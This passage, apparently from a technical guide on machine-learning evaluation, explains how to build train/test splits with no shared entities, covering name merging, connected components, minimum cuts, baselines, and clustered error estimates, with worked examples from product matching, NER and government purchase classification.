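| Cross-encoder | 88.7 | 83.2 | 65.1 |
| Generative matcher | 88.9 | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.3 | 82.2 | 94.0 |

The last column comes from a dataset of book records whose fields vary from record to record. In 82% of its matching test pairs, the two records have a combination of fields that never occurs in training or validation. The cross-encoder and the generative matcher are nearly tied on held-out products but 26 points apart on unfamiliar layouts. The 2017 study found a similar pattern with code numbers and questions. The bi-encoder is clearly the worst of the three on held-out products but beats the cross-encoder by 21 points on unfamiliar layouts.

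This comparison is harder to interpret than the one by Levy and colleagues, because the layouts come from a different and much smaller dataset, with 414 test pairs. The cross-encoder's score on that dataset also varied widely between training runs (standard deviation 14 points). However, Zhang and colleagues traced the gap to the unfamiliar layouts by examining the original data and building rebalanced versions of it.

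With many lookalikes, the generative matcher scored 83.9, well above the 70.1 that RoBERTa reached in 2023 with the same number of training pairs. It also beat the best 2023 score on familiar products with that much training, 80.0. But Zhang and colleagues tested only held-out products, so their results cannot show whether the gap between familiar and held-out products has closed. GPT-4.1-mini came within two points of the generative matcher on both product tests without any fine-tuning, so a high score on held-out products doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning taught the model to match them.

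The gap seems to persist in other fine-tuned systems. The University of Mannheim's *Billiger.de Products* is a German and English benchmark with the same adjustable share of held-out products. The strongest supervised matchers did well in easy conditions but considerably worse when the test set contained difficult product variants or held-out products. GPT-5.2, without fine-tuning, performed best in every language combination. Karapiperis, Papadakis and Koubarakis (2026), in *Real-World End-to-End Product Entity Resolution*, also write that fine-tuned matchers often lose accuracy on entities absent from training, though their experiments cover only systems without task-specific fine-tuning.

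The Mannheim benchmark also suggests holding out combinations of languages. Matchers trained on German pairs kept much of their performance when both records were in English, but lost around ten F1 points when one was in German and the other in English. A company that compares prices across borders would need to hold out mixed-language pairs, since a test in English alone would miss most of this drop.

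### The case against keeping entities apart

Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, tested their system on a random split and on a split with no terms shared between the training and test sets, and argued that the random one is closer to real use. The system predicts whether one term names a category that includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog", using word vectors and the phrases that link the two terms in Wikipedia. Its F1 was 0.901 on the random split and 0.700 on the split with no shared terms.

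Their main argument is that a system in use usually gets a new pair in which at least one term appeared in training. If training shows that "animal" is nearly always a category, that is true and useful information about the next pair containing "animal", and a system that didn't use it would make more mistakes. On this view, a split with no terms shared between training and test penalises a system for using information it is supposed to learn.

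Shwartz and colleagues also found that training on separate vocabularies made the system itself worse. With the random split, it learned specific patterns, such as "X is a Y published", which is a good sign that Y is a category like "magazine". With separate vocabularies, it learned only the general pattern "X is Y", which also fits a remark like "chocolate is a big problem". They therefore attribute the drop to over-generalisation rather than the loss of memorised terms. The split also reduced the dataset from 70,679 pairs to 28,295, and the training set from 49,475 to 20,335, which probably accounts for some of the drop.

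WDC Products also supports their position. In one version of the benchmark, a system must identify which of 500 known products an offer describes, which is the task the manufacturer with 300 products faces. An entity-level split is impossible here because the system has no label for a product outside the list. With the medium-sized training set and the same share of lookalikes as before, R-SupCon scored 89.8 and RoBERTa 61.3. A manufacturer that chose between them by their scores on held-out products would have rejected R-SupCon, even though it is much better for the manufacturer's purpose.

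Shwartz and colleagues are right about the situation they describe. If only the pair is new in use, the team should hold out pairs, and the rule that the split should match the claim gives the same answer. But whether only the pair is new depends on how people will use the system. Shwartz and colleagues "suspect" that pairs of two unfamiliar terms are uncommon, but they did not measure this. The assumption is false for a price-comparison site, which keeps receiving products outside its training data.

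A random split also supports a narrower claim than people often make. It can show that a system is useful for further pairs of terms from the same vocabulary, but because of lexical memorisation, it cannot show that the system compares the two terms. Over-generalisation is a good reason to train the final system on all the data, which a team can do after testing.

A team should report both scores if users will ask about both familiar and held-out entities, or if it doesn't know what proportion of requests will be about each. Readers can then work out the accuracy for their own case. If accuracy is 90% on familiar entities and 60% on held-out ones, it will be 84% for a user who asks about held-out entities in one request out of five, and 75% for a user who does so in one out of two. (F1 scores do not average in this way.) A comparison of methods also requires both scores, because the ranking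 can reverse, as it did for R-SupCon. Anyone who publishes a dataset should provide both splits, because later users will have different claims to test. *HyperLex* (Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, 2016) does this for a set of 2,616 word pairs.

A team that tests on held-out entities should also tune on held-out entities. Developers use a validation set to choose settings and to decide when to stop training. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that if the validation set shares terms with the training set, this process favours settings that encourage memorisation, which then do worse on a test set with other terms. They therefore gave each of the three sets its own vocabulary. In WDC Products, however, the validation offers concern the same 500 products as the training offers, so the published scores on held-out products may be lower than the systems could have reached with better settings.

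### Six splits in one benchmark

A benchmark from August 2026 already includes several of these tests. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) uses it to study steering, which means changing a model's internal state while it runs to correct its answers. The benchmark has more than 72 million examples built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In each example, the model must decide whether a second statement follows from the first or contradicts it. For instance, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob".

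The last column gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Yuan and Vlachos neither fine-tuned nor steered for this measurement.

| Split | What differs from the training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | 65.2% |
| Entities, by removal | Evaluation sets leave out all training entities | 68.1% |
| Entities, by replacement | Evaluation sets use entirely different entity names | 49.9% |
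| Length | Reasoning takes two steps instead of one | 99.5% |
| Pairs | Entities occur with different relations | 49.8% |
| Relations | All relations are different | 99.5% |

The label mix explains these scores much better than Yuan and Vlachos's view that the model's reasoning is sensitive to which entities and relations the training and evaluation sets share. Their view can't be right, because the model never trained on the benchmark's training set, so nothing in it was familiar. Across the six splits together, the model was right on 99.7% of the statements that follow and on none of the contradictions, so it almost always answered "follows". Its accuracy on each split is therefore close to the share of examples for which "follows" is correct. That share must be about half in the two splits with the lowest scores and nearly 100% in the two with the highest.

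The choice of splits is still good, and a team could use it to find out which kinds of change a fine-tuned model can handle. The team would need to give every test set the same mix of correct answers, or report accuracy separately for each correct answer. It should also score the model on every test set before fine-tuning, because any differences in accuracy at that stage come from the test sets.

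## Building a split with no shared entities

If every example concerns one entity and every entity has one name, an entity-level split takes a few lines of code. Real datasets are rarely so tidy, and most of the work goes into matching names and dealing with examples that mention several entities. A team can proceed in seven steps:

1. List every entity that each example mentions, including any in the answer.
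2. Merge the different names and spellings of each entity under one identifier.
3. Decide which roles count: the subject of a question, its answer, or any passing mention.
4. Group the examples that share an entity in a role that counts.
5. Assign whole groups to the training, validation or test set.
6. Adjust the assignment until each set has enough examples of every class.
7. Check that no identifier occurs in more than one set.

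The validation set needs its own entities too, for the reason Shwartz and colleagues gave. Paraphrases and other derived examples should come after step 5, so each one stays on the same side of the split as its source. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a benchmark of personal names from the history of the Mongol world, assigned 17 people to the development set and 67 to the test set before generating pairs of names for models to compare.

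### Which mentions count

In the invented dataset, the question "In what country was Astrid Lindgren born?" has Lindgren as its subject and Sweden as its answer. If only subjects count as entities, the dataset has 1,000 groups of five questions. If answers count too, everyone born in Sweden joins Lindgren's group. Albert Einstein was born in Germany and became an American citizen, so he links the people born in Germany to the American citizens. A few more people like him would connect most of the dataset into one group. Grouping by subject is usually enough to support a claim about new people.

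Answers matter to the split when they are the same kind of entity as the subjects. A training question about whom Marie Curie married reveals the answer to a test question about whom Pierre Curie married. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Inside-Out*, where they trained a classifier to judge a language model's answers from its internal state. For questions about marriage, they made sure no subject in the training set was an answer in the test set, and vice versa. They did not apply this rule to questions about record labels, so the same label could be an answer in both sets.

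Passing mentions are harder to judge. A biography of Lindgren in the training set might mention "the Swedish director Ingmar Bergman", which helps with a test question about Bergman's citizenship. For question answering, a reasonable rule is that the subject of a test question must not appear anywhere in the training text. Training entities can still appear in passing in a test passage, because such a mention gives the model no advance information about the test subject.

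### One entity, several names

The usual way to merge names is to link each mention to an identifier in a public database such as Wikidata. Aperstein and colleagues did this for IRC-Bench, but only 51.2% of their entities have an alias listed there, so a search for known aliases may miss other names. An entity can also have several identifiers, as some did in the original data behind *VitaGraph* (2025), a cleaned-up collection of biomedical facts. A fact withheld under one identifier could then appear in training under another. When duplicate relations were also counted, the share of interactions leaked between the training and test sets was 0.655 for protein pairs and 0.187 for a drug-repurposing task.

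A language model can do much of the merging. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5.1 list facts about one person, then about each entity in those facts, and so on. The smaller GPT-5-mini decided whether each new name belonged to an entity already in the collection, using context and short descriptions of the candidates. This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. Hu and colleagues then checked 100 decisions of each kind by hand.

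| What they checked | Errors per 100 |
|---|---|
| Merges of different names | 9 |
| Merges of identical names | 2 |
| Entities with identical names kept apart | 0 |
| Entities with an unmerged duplicate | 5 |

Unmerged duplicates are the errors that cause leaks. If 5% of entities have an unmerged duplicate and 80% of entities go to training, about 4% of the held-out entities also appear in training, which is 8 of the 200 held-out people. The true duplicate rate could be higher, because Hu and colleagues looked for duplicates only among the 20 most similar names.

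Merging different entities by mistake does little harm when each example has one entity, but it adds false links when examples have several. The collection has 309 entities called "Faculty of Law", one per university. Merging them by name would put documents about 309 universities into a single group.

Simple spelling comparisons can miss different names for the same entity. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026), which holds out place names rather than places, compares names by their runs of three to five characters. It groups two names if at least 80% of the runs found in either name appear in both. "Stan Coveleski" and the misspelling "Stan Covaleski" score only about 50 to 60%, because one changed letter alters a dozen runs. A team that wants to catch misspellings needs a lower threshold and a person to check the matches. No sensible threshold would match Astrid Lindgren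 with her maiden name, Astrid Ericsson.

A training example about one entity can reveal the answer for a different entity. If the task is to name the country where a company is based, a training example about Meta helps the model answer a test question about Instagram, which Meta owns, so the team should put subsidiaries on the same side of the split as their parent companies. This is probably unnecessary if the task is to find the answer in a passage.

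Products that differ only in colour or storage size raise the same issue. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026) merges or removes software packages with the same name and version, identical files or very similar code before splitting the collection. A shop could do the same with product variants, unless it wants to know how the model does on new variants of familiar products.

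### How much an alias gives away

The training data may call a footballer Edson Arantes do Nascimento while the test set calls him Pelé. Whether this overlap matters depends on how well the model connects the two names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) studied such connections in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* using RedirectQA, a dataset of questions about the same facts under different names. The names come from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. The dataset covers 14,672 facts and pairs the main name with another name in 15,888 cases.

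Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o-mini, and found that every model's answers sometimes switched between right and wrong when only the form of an entity's name changed. The models were most consistent across spelling variants, such as a missing accent, less consistent across misspellings and other common errors, and least consistent across aliases and abbreviations. Initialisms like "NYT" were especially difficult. Larger models tended to be more consistent, so today's leading models may do better.

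In a pilot test, Pythia-12B, a model from 2023, answered correctly under only one of the two names in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. Of the 7,106 questions it answered correctly under the main name, it got about 40% wrong under the other name. In another 608 pairs, it was right only under the other name.

Knowledge carries over between an entity's names to some extent. For models with public pretraining data, Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy under an alternative name rose with the number of times the pretraining text mentioned the entity under any name, even after controlling for how often that alternative name appeared. This is a correlation, and it concerns pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but it is a good reason to put all of an entity's names on the same side of a split. The aliases that software is most likely to miss probably also leak the least, since models connect them least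 reliably to the entity's other names.

A team should merge an entity's different names only to group examples, and leave the text of the examples as it is. It should also check that the training and test sets have a similar mix of full names, abbreviations and nicknames. If the mix differs, the model may do badly on held-out entities because of the form of their names rather than because the entities are new.

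The accuracy of merging also depends on the model that does it. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether two names meant the same thing, its balanced accuracy was 52.2%, against 50% for chance, and it recognised only a third of the true matches. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a different set of 100 cases, with context and descriptions of the candidates, and it agreed with human judgements 99% of the time.

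### When one entity joins everything

Once the names are settled, the team can link every pair of examples that share an entity. A connected component is a set of examples that are all linked to each other, directly or through other members, and to nothing outside the set. A split has no shared entities exactly when each component lies entirely on one side. These six invented documents show how that can fail.

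| Document | Entities |
|---|---|
| 1 | Steve Jobs, Apple, United States |
| 2 | Apple, Steve Wozniak |
| 3 | Alan Turing, Princeton University, United States |
| 4 | Alan Turing, Bletchley Park |
| 5 | Marie Curie, Warren Harding, United States |
| 6 | Marie Curie, Sorbonne |

Apple links documents 1 and 2, Turing links 3 and 4, and Curie links 5 and 6. "United States" then links 1, 3 and 5, so all six documents form one component, and any split would leave at least one entity on both sides. Documents 2 and 6 share no entity, but they are connected through documents 1 and 5.

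This also happens in real data. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 93% of Wikipedia's pages belong to one connected component. Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, studied the effect of combining two rules for linking passages, one that links passages with nearly the same wording and one that links passages from the same document. In Doc2Dial, a collection of government-service documents, the largest component held 1.3% of the passages under the first rule and 1.6% under the second, but 98.8% under both together. In a collection of repair guides, the largest component grew from under 0.2% to 41.6%. In the four other collections it stayed below 14%, so the outcome is hard to predict without computing it.

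Zheng and Xu use two figures that a team can calculate before splitting the data. One is the share of examples in the largest component. The other is the effective number of components, 1 / Σ*p*², where *p* is each component's share of the examples. The effective number is 1 for the six documents above and would be 3 without "United States". For Doc2Dial under both rules, it is 1.02.

A large component can still go into the training set if it fits, as a component with 41.6% of the data does when the training set holds 80%. But the test set then contains only small components, whose entities share examples with few others and are probably more obscure.

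### Discard, ignore or cut

One remedy is to discard examples that share an entity with the other side of the split. If documents 5 and 6 are the test set, the team can remove documents 1 and 3 from training, which halves the training set. Or it can remove just document 5 from the test set, which leaves only one test document.

The 2018 dataset *Instantiation* pairs entities with categories and divides its test data into 83 small folds. For each fold, all training and validation pairs that share an entity or category with the fold are removed. If a fold pairs George Washington with President of the United States, for example, every pair containing either one is removed from the training and validation data for that fold. Larger folds would remove more pairs, so the number of folds was chosen to keep the training set at 90% of its original size on average. Each fold needs its own training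 run, which takes little compute for a small classifier, but fine-tuning a large language model 83 times would take a lot.

A single split usually loses more examples. *RankAlign* (2025) uses pairs of a word and its category. Holding out 10 of the 44 categories left 3,013 training and 1,005 test examples. Requiring that no word or category appear on both sides reduced these to 2,676 and 419, or 23% fewer in total. Shwartz and colleagues lost 60% of their pairs in a similar way.

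Discarding the examples that connect otherwise separate groups helps. Araz, Lizarraga and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification*, had records of which music tracks reuse parts of which others. When they split these records at random, 54% of the test tracks also appeared in the training or validation set. One connected component held more than half of the 170,340 tracks, joined together by tracks that descend from several popular recordings, such as "Amen, Brother" by the Winstons and "Think" by Lyn Collins. The researchers removed the tracks in this component that borrow from more than one source, rather than the popular recordings themselves. The dataset lost 23% of its tracks, including those left without any link, but the giant component broke into about 9,000 small ones. Araz and colleagues call the result "leakage-aware rather than leakage-free", partly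 because missing records may hide some links.

Another remedy is to ignore very common entities when linking examples. Without "United States", the six documents form three components of two documents each, and the team can hold out any one of them. It must then report that "United States" occurs in both the training and test sets, and how many test examples mention it. Ignoring an entity is reasonable if training examples that mention it give little information about the test answers. Ignoring "United States" would be a mistake if the task were to answer questions about countries.

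The third remedy keeps every example and accepts some overlap. It weights each link by the number of entities the two documents share, then uses a minimum cut to divide the documents into sets of the required sizes with the smallest total weight of links between sets. In the example, every link has weight 1, and the smallest total for a two-document test set is 2. Holding out documents 5 and 6 gives this total, as does holding out documents 2 and 4. The first choice is better because only "United States" appears on both sides and document 6 is clean. In the second, Apple and Alan Turing appear on both sides and neither test document is clean.

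The two choices tie because the total counts pairs of documents. An entity in *a* training documents and *b* test documents adds *a* × *b* to the total. An entity in 800 training documents and 200 test documents adds 160,000, while one in a single document on each side adds 1, so common entities largely determine where the cut falls. A team can avoid this by ignoring the most common entities before making the cut. In the example, holding out documents 5 and 6 would then give a total of 0, while holding out 2 and 4 would still give 2.

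### Minimum cut for named entity recognition

Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, used a minimum cut to split datasets for named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names in a text and labels each by type, such as person or place. They weighted each link by the number of shared entities and used METIS, a graph-partitioning program, to make training, development and test sets in the original proportions.

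According to the paper's text, the overlap fell to zero on four of the seven datasets (ACE05, SciERC, GENIA and ADE) and fell substantially on CoNLL03, CoNLL04 and NYT. One figure caption also lists CoNLL04 as having no overlap. Babl and colleagues count two mentions as the same entity only if they have the same type and exactly the same words, including capitalization. "US" and "United States" therefore count as different entities, so a split with zero overlap can still have the same entity in both the training and test sets under different names.

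Zero overlap also means no two linked documents are in different sets, so the largest component must lie entirely in one set, most likely the training set. The test set would then consist of documents whose names rarely occur elsewhere, or that contain no names.

The split ignores entity types, so one of the sets can end up with very few examples of a rare type. Babl and colleagues wanted at least 20 examples of each type, and ACE05 and GENIA fell short. Changing the proportions to 80% training, 10% development and 10% test fixed this on both datasets and kept the overlap at zero. They recommend trying different proportions and checking the type counts each time.

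### Scoring new names on an existing test set

Changing the split of an established benchmark makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Babl and colleagues therefore also give a way to estimate F1 on new names without changing the split. Recall, *R*, is the share of the correct names that the model finds. Precision, *P*, is the share of the names it marks that are correct. Their formula is

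F1(clean) = 2*PR*(clean) / (*P* + *R*(clean)),

where *R*(clean) is recall on only those test names that do not occur in training, and *P* is precision on the original test set.

Babl and colleagues explain the choice of *P* with the sentence "Alice and Bob meet at Checkpoint Charlie". Suppose a model marks Alice, Bob and Charlie as people, and Alice occurred in training. Two of its three predictions are correct, so *P* is 2/3. If only new names counted as correct, precision would fall to 1/3, which is unfair because the correct prediction of Alice would count as an error. Removing Alice from the predictions gives a fairer 1/2, but requires filtering every model's output. They use the unfiltered precision because it is simpler. It is never lower than the filtered precision, so the formula tends to understate the drop in F1.

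The largest drop was for ASP, a model built on Flan-T5, on the NYT dataset. Its recall was 94.42% on all names and 68.66% on new ones. Its original F1 of 94.39 implies a precision of about 94.36, so

F1(clean) = 2 × 94.36 × 68.66 / (94.36 + 68.66) = 79.48.

F1 therefore fell by 14.91 points, although recall fell by 25.76. Drops in F1 for all three models ranged from 1.62 to 14.91 points.

| Dataset | Contamination | DiffusionNER | ASP | ITER |
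|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciERC | 50% | 1.62 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| ACE05 | 70% | 8.85 | 6.34 | 6.84 |
| GENIA | 74% | 3.19 | Training failed | 3.67 |
| CoNLL04 | 83% | 2.27 | 3.19 | 2.02 |
| NYT | 99% | 7.68 | 14.91 | 12.36 |

The amount of overlap predicts the drop poorly, since CoNLL04 has more overlap than ACE05 but a much smaller drop. New names may also be harder to recognise for other reasons. To test the effect of overlap more directly, Babl and colleagues trained 825 models on training sets of a fixed size for each dataset, varying the share of overlapping examples from 0 to 100%. This share correlated with F1 at 0.52 for names that occurred in training and 0.18 for new names, so overlap mainly helped with names the models had already seen. However, the training sets with more overlap also contained more names, which may account for some of the effect.

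All three models have fewer than 500 million parameters. Babl and colleagues say their results may not apply to large language models, which they did not test. The formula works for any model that marks names, so a team can check whether the results apply to its own model by scoring the same output twice.

### Balancing the classes and checking the result

If each example belongs to one group, a team can shuffle the groups and add them to the test set until it has enough examples. Scikit-learn has functions that keep groups together and try to balance the classes. The problem is harder when groups overlap. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, proved that finding the split with the least leakage is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm always finds the best split in a manageable time as the data grows. Their software,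 DataSAIL, instead looks for a good split by gathering similar items into a limited number of clusters and assigning whole clusters to the sets.

DataSAIL can also balance the classes while it reduces leakage. For a set meant to hold a share *s* of the data, it requires at least (1 − δ)*sn* of a class's *n* examples, where δ is the tolerance. A 20% test set with a tolerance of 10% would need at least 18 of a class's 100 examples. Joeres and colleagues warn that without this rule, classes can be divided very unevenly when similar items tend to have the same label. If each example has two entities, such as a drug and a protein, the software discards any example whose entities are assigned to different sets. That can upset the balance, so a team should count the examples in each class afterward.

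DataSAIL can prevent similar entities, as well as identical ones, from appearing in both the training and test sets. Joeres and colleagues caution that this underestimates performance if the model will mostly be used on entities similar to those in its training data.

The final check should confirm that no two of the training, validation and test sets share an entity identifier, apart from any entities the team has chosen to ignore. The team should also search the training text for every name and known alias of each test entity, and repeat the search whenever it adds data, as *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* did after generating aliases.

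These checks can't find duplicates that have a different identifier and an unlisted name. One way to look for them is to compare each of 100 random test entities with the 20 most similar names in the training set, as Hu and colleagues did within their collection. If none of the 100 has a duplicate, the duplicate rate among all test entities could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

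## Baselines, separate scores and error bars

Suppose a model fine-tuned on data about the 800 training people correctly answers 60% of the 1,000 questions about the 200 held-out people. The team can't judge that figure on its own, because the model may have scored 58% before fine-tuning, and it might have scored 55% on questions about a different 200 people.

### Four baselines

| Baseline | How it answers | What a similar score would suggest |
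|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, no examples | The pretrained model gets only the question | Fine-tuning added little |
| Untuned model, several examples | The prompt also contains a few solved questions | Fine-tuning mainly taught the form of the answer |
| Most common answer | It always gives the most frequent training answer to that question | The model may only have learned which answers are common |
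| Nearest neighbour | It finds the most similar training question and copies its answer | Resemblance to training examples may explain the score |

The team should give the untuned model the same test questions and scoring as the fine-tuned one, and test it both with and without solved examples in its prompt. Any examples should be about people in the training set. Both versions are needed because a pretrained model may not know what form an answer should take. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that two language models pretrained on Wikipedia articles and educational documents gave no valid answers to multiple-choice questions until they had further training. Almost any fine-tuning would look successful compared with such a score. A few solved examples often fix the format, so the gain over the untuned model with examples is usually the better estimate of what fine-tuning contributed.

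The most-common-answer baseline needs to be computed separately for each of the five questions. On an entity-level split, a nearest-neighbour system has no training question about the same person to copy from, but it may find one about somebody with a similar name. On a random split it can do very well, as did the one that matched BART on Natural Questions. Randomised labels and random model weights are further controls for cues that remain after the split.

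### Baselines for 1.26 million government purchases

*Spend Classification Without Leakage*, a September 2026 study by Harshit Gupta, shows how much baselines can add. The task is to assign each purchase a code from a standard catalogue of goods and services, based on a short description such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT". California's 343,484 usable purchase records have short item names (median 19 characters) and use 13,399 codes. Washington State's 914,683 purchases from Amazon have full product titles and use 2,629 codes. Only 40% of the Washington records have a code at the finest of the catalogue's four levels, the level used for all scores below.

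Government offices keep buying the same things, so under a random split about 61% of test rows in each state have a description that also occurs in training. Gupta compared this split with three others. The grouped split keeps all rows with the same description together, the time split trains on earlier purchases and tests on later ones, and the supplier split holds out whole suppliers. The table gives the percentage of correct codes.

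| Data and model | Random | Grouped | Time | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, most common code | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| California, naive Bayes | 45.9 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 33.7 |
| California, nearest neighbour (words) | 43.0 | 34.5 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| California, nearest neighbour (embeddings) | 45.9 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 31.7 |
| California, DistilBERT | 43.8 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 32.6 |
| Washington, most common code | 4.1 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
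| Washington, naive Bayes | 78.9 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| Washington, nearest neighbour (words) | 87.5 | 79.5 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| Washington, nearest neighbour (embeddings) | 88.7 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 85.0 |
| Washington, DistilBERT | 87.1 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 85.8 |

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that works from word counts. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a pretrained language model uses to represent the meaning of a text. DistilBERT is a small pretrained language model with 67 million parameters. Gupta fine-tuned it on up to 200,000 rows.

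On California's data, DistilBERT scores lower than naive Bayes under every split. Under the grouped split it scores 40.4%, while always predicting the most common code scores 4.1%, so a study with only the most-common-code baseline would have made DistilBERT look much better.

Always predicting the most common training code is still a baseline worth including, because it can show when a split has changed the mix of answers. In California, this baseline is right for 3.7% of test rows under the random split and 0.1% under the supplier split, so that code hardly occurs among the held-out suppliers. Part of DistilBERT's drop from 43.8% to 32.6% probably comes from this change in the mix of purchases.

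The study doesn't test an untuned model or a large language model. DistilBERT could not be used untuned because it needs a newly trained output layer to choose among the codes. The closest substitute is the nearest-neighbour system with embeddings, which looks up training rows using a pretrained model not fine-tuned on purchases. Under the grouped split, it scores within 0.7 points of DistilBERT in California and 1.8 points in Washington.

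### Two measures of what repetition adds

A team should also score repeated and novel test rows separately. For DistilBERT on California's data, the percentages are:

| Split | Repeated descriptions | Novel descriptions | All test rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.0 | 29.6 | 43.8 |
| Grouped | None in the test set | 40.4 | 40.4 |
| Time | 53.1 | 27.1 | 40.4 |
| Supplier | 45.5 | 22.4 | 32.6 |

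Under the random split, the model does 24.4 points worse on novel descriptions than on repeated ones, but changing to the grouped split lowers performance by only 3.4 points. The 24.4-point gap is between two kinds of test row for one trained model, while the 3.4-point drop is between two models with different training and test rows.

With the training set capped at 200,000 rows, 58.2% of the random split's test rows had a description that also appeared in training. Accuracy was 54.0 on those rows and 29.6 on the rest, so the overall score was 0.582 × 54.0 + 0.418 × 29.6 = 43.8. If grouping had only removed the repeated rows, the score would have fallen by 14.2 points, to 29.6. But accuracy on novel descriptions was 10.8 points higher under the grouped split, so the score fell by only 3.4 points.

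One reason Gupta gives is that grouping makes the training set more varied. The novel rows also differ between the two splits. By the overlap formula given earlier, a test row whose description occurs five times in the data is very rarely novel under a random split, so the random split's novel rows are mostly one-off purchases. The grouped test set also includes popular items, with all their rows, and these are probably easier because similar items occur in training.

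The overall score can hide these differences. DistilBERT scores 40.4% under both the grouped split and the time split, even though about half of the time split's test rows repeat a description from the training set.

A second model can help check whether held-out entities are simply harder, as Gemma did for the Sanskrit entities. *It's All Training* tested a language model trained only on synthetic text based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The test covered 500 subjects of those articles and 600 held-out subjects, matched for page views and for the share of people among them. The model declined to answer for about 20% of the training subjects and 67% of the held-out ones. When it answered, 82% of its checkable claims about the training subjects were correct, compared with 62% for the held-out ones. For OLMoE, a model trained on web text, these accuracy figures were 83% and 81%, so the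 held-out subjects were probably not much harder. This was a pretraining experiment, but in a fine-tuning study the untuned model could provide the same comparison as OLMoE.

Refusals also need a separate score. Counting the claims in them would have raised the held-out figure from 62% to 77%, largely because the model's statements that it didn't know something would have counted as correct claims.

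### A tie that hides a difference

Under the random split, Washington's word-based nearest-neighbour system and DistilBERT are practically tied, at 87.5% and 87.1%. A team that saw only those figures would reasonably choose the nearest-neighbour system, which needs no fine-tuning. DistilBERT scores higher under the grouped split, by 83.0% to 79.5%, and also under the time and supplier splits.

Gupta finds this change of order in only one of the two states, but he leaves the embedding system out of the comparison. Including it strengthens the effect, because the embedding system beats DistilBERT under the random split by 1.6 points in Washington and 2.1 in California, but loses to it under the grouped split by 1.8 and 0.7 points respectively.

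The choice of measure can reverse the result again. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all codes, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. On Washington's grouped split, the embedding system scores 39.7 and DistilBERT 26.8. DistilBERT's lead in accuracy therefore comes from common codes, and an office that cares most about unusual purchases should probably prefer the embedding system.

### Held-out descriptions are not held-out entities

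The grouped split holds out item text, so if two sellers describe the same battery in different words, one description can go to training and the other to the test set. Only the supplier split holds out entities in the strict sense, and those entities are companies. Even in that split, about 45% of California's test rows and 42% of Washington's repeat a training description, because different suppliers sell the same products. This overlap is fine for a claim about new suppliers, but a claim about new products would require splitting by product identifier, which only some of Washington's rows have.

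### The highest possible score

In California's data, 15,383 descriptions appear under more than one code, and they make up 47.6% of all rows. A model that reads only the description cannot get all of these rows right. Its best strategy is to give each description its most frequent code. If a description has one code six times and another four times, this gets six of the ten rows right. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 79.4% for California and 98.4% for Washington, so a score of 75% would be close to the maximum in California but far below it in Washington.

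The real limit is probably lower, because a description that occurs only once can't show a conflict and counts as fully predictable. Some conflicts aren't buyers' mistakes, because California kept only the first code when a purchase order had several.

### A check against real use

Gupta also compared his benchmark with SpendSide, a commercial product in pilot use at three organisations. During August, reviewers accepted 351 of the 1,084 suggestions they considered (32.4%, 95% interval 29.7% to 35.2%). The product uses its model only when an item matches no earlier coded purchase, so Gupta compared the acceptance rate with accuracy on novel California descriptions, which was 31.9% for naive Bayes and 34.8% for the nearest-neighbour system with embeddings.

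This agreement is weak evidence. The two benchmark figures that Gupta calls leak-free come from the novel rows of the random split, while the grouped split gives 40.8% and 39.7%, both well outside the interval. The novel rows may still be the better comparison, since items with no earlier purchase are often one-offs. However, the organisations use their own categories instead of California's, and their acceptance rates differ by up to nine points. Gupta also founded the company that develops SpendSide, and no independent party checked the pilot figures. He discloses this and calls the result corroboration rather than validation. The benchmark uses only public data, so anyone can rerun it.

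### Questions about one entity are not independent

The usual standard error treats each answer as independent, but answers about the same person tend to be right or wrong together. A model trained on a lot of text about Astrid Lindgren may get all five questions about her right, while one that confuses her with somebody else may miss them all.

Let *n* be the number of test questions, *m* the number per entity, and *ρ* the correlation between scores on two questions about the same entity. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), *ρ* is the share of the variance in scores that lies between groups instead of within them. If each score has variance σ², the total for one entity has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ*σ². The usual formula leaves out the second term. The true variance is therefore 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as large as the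 usual formula gives, and the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With *n* = 5,000, *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.3, the effective sample size is 5,000 / 3.7, or about 1,350. The standard error at 50% accuracy rises from 0.71 to 1.36 percentage points. The effective sample size would be 5,000 if *ρ* were 0 and 500, one per entity, if *ρ* were 1. When entities have different numbers of questions, using the average for *m* gives a reasonable approximation.

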